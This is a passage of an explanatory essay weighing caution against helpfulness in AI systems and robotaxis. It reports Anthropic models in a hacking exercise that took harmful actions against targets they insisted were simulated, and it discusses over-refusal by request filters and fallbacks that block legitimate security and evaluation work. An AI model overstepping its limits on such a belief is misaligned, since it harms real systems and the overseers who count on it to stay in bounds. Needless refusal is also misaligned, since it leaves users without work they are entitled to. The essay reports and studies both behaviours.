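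Such a bias is dangerous because the threshold for going ahead is so high. If breaking into a real company is 1,000 times as bad as completing the exercise is good, a model should go ahead only if it is at least 99.9% sure that the target is simulated. In the most serious incident, the model kept asserting that it was in a simulation. When Anthropic reran parts of the incident with stronger signs that the target was real, the model acknowledged possible harm more often but behaved much the same, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous.

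These models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to released versions, and their task was to attack a computer system. Anthropic considers the behavior unlikely in ordinary use. Newer models took harmful actions less often in a simulated version of the exercise, about 30% of the time compared with 80%.

Overreach can also go unnoticed for months. One of the incidents happened in January 2026, but Anthropic didn't find it until August because its first search had missed a set of transcripts. It then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe. A search like that can uncover a past break-in, but a safe task that nobody let an agent attempt leaves no transcript to find.

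### Cheaper ways to be cautious

A false refusal costs less if the system can offer something else. Suppose the fallback brings a benefit *B*′ to a harmless user and does harm *H*′ in the hands of a harmful one. The system should then give its full answer only when

$$p < \frac{B-B'}{(B-B')+(H-H')}.$$

Suppose both filters send flagged requests to a weaker model instead of refusing them. If that model provides 80% of the benefit and 10% of the harm, each false alarm loses a fifth as much benefit as a refusal would, and catching a harmful request still prevents 90% of the harm. Filter A is now better whenever one harm outweighs about 9 full refusals, down from 40, so a good fallback justifies a stricter filter.

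Anthropic adopted this approach in June 2026. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that the company had limited its Mythos-class models to a handful of organizations before releasing one with added safeguards, Claude Fable 5, to the public. According to Anthropic's support page, automated checks screen every request and send those about offensive hacking, along with many biology questions that have both harmless and harmful uses, to a less capable model, Opus. Constellation Research quotes the company as expecting Opus to answer most of the blocked legitimate requests helpfully.

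*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, estimates that the checks fire about 5% of the time. It defends them on the grounds that the public would otherwise have had the weaker model 100% of the time. That is the right comparison for deciding whether to release the model this way, but it is less helpful for deciding how strict the checks should be, because more precise checks might cut the 5% to 1%, a goal the commentary also supports.

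Excess caution also affects some users more than others. Anthropic tells people who do routine cybersecurity work to expect frequent fallbacks, so an average of 5% understates what they lose. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organizations couldn't fully evaluate Fable 5 because it refused some of their test prompts or passed them to Opus.

Another fallback is to ask a person, which works well as long as few systems send requests at once. If staff can handle 20 requests a minute and 10 arrive, hardly any car waits. If 40 arrive, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and a car that joins it after half an hour waits another half hour. Waymo's cars were in this position when the lights failed, because the same event made all of them uncertain.

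A driverless car that can't get help usually stops. Engineers call this a minimal risk condition, but *When Stopping Fails* (Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of stops that caused harm or obstruction. In 2023, for example, about ten robotaxis stopped at once in the traffic lanes of one San Francisco neighborhood, blocking its narrow streets. In 2026, a driverless car in Austin reportedly stopped in the path of an emergency vehicle responding to a fatal shooting.

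### The case for strong caution and the case against it

People who favor strong caution can point out that a developer can later lift a needless ban but can't undo a death. Software also repeats its mistakes across vehicles, as when three Waymo cars entered the same lane closure on the same day. And a firm prohibition doesn't rely on the system to judge when the risk is small enough to cross a boundary, a judgment that failed in the cybersecurity incidents.

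The best reply is that people may never lift the ban, because it stops them from collecting the evidence that would show it is needless. Similarly, in medicine, Djulbegovic and colleagues note that only about 20% of recommendations rest on consistent, high-quality evidence, and argue that strictly requiring such evidence may lead mainly to undertreatment. Caution also doesn't guarantee safety. Autoware overreacted to other cars and still hit pedestrians, and the stalled robotaxi avoided a collision but held up an ambulance.

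Strong caution can increase harm when the people a system turns away choose something riskier. Someone who can't get a robotaxi may drive instead. Waymo reports that over more than 270 million miles, its cars had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than comparable human drivers would have had. If that holds for this trip, a human driver is more than five times as likely to have a crash with injuries. Forbidding the robotaxi then increases the expected harm, so no value of *H* can justify the ban.

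A defender of caution can answer that an average is weak evidence of how a car will handle unusual situations. A car can have an excellent record over millions of miles and still not recognize a closed freeway lane. Bryan Reimer, an MIT researcher whom Sataua interviewed, adds that Waymo keeps changing its software and vehicles, so its older record may not reflect how its current cars drive.

California's freeway ban was narrow enough to take both arguments into account. It left Waymo free to operate on ordinary streets, where the company provides more than half a million rides a week. Waymo can resume freeway service once it shows that its cars respond safely to construction zones and emergency vehicles. It is still testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel, so it can gather evidence that could get the ban lifted.
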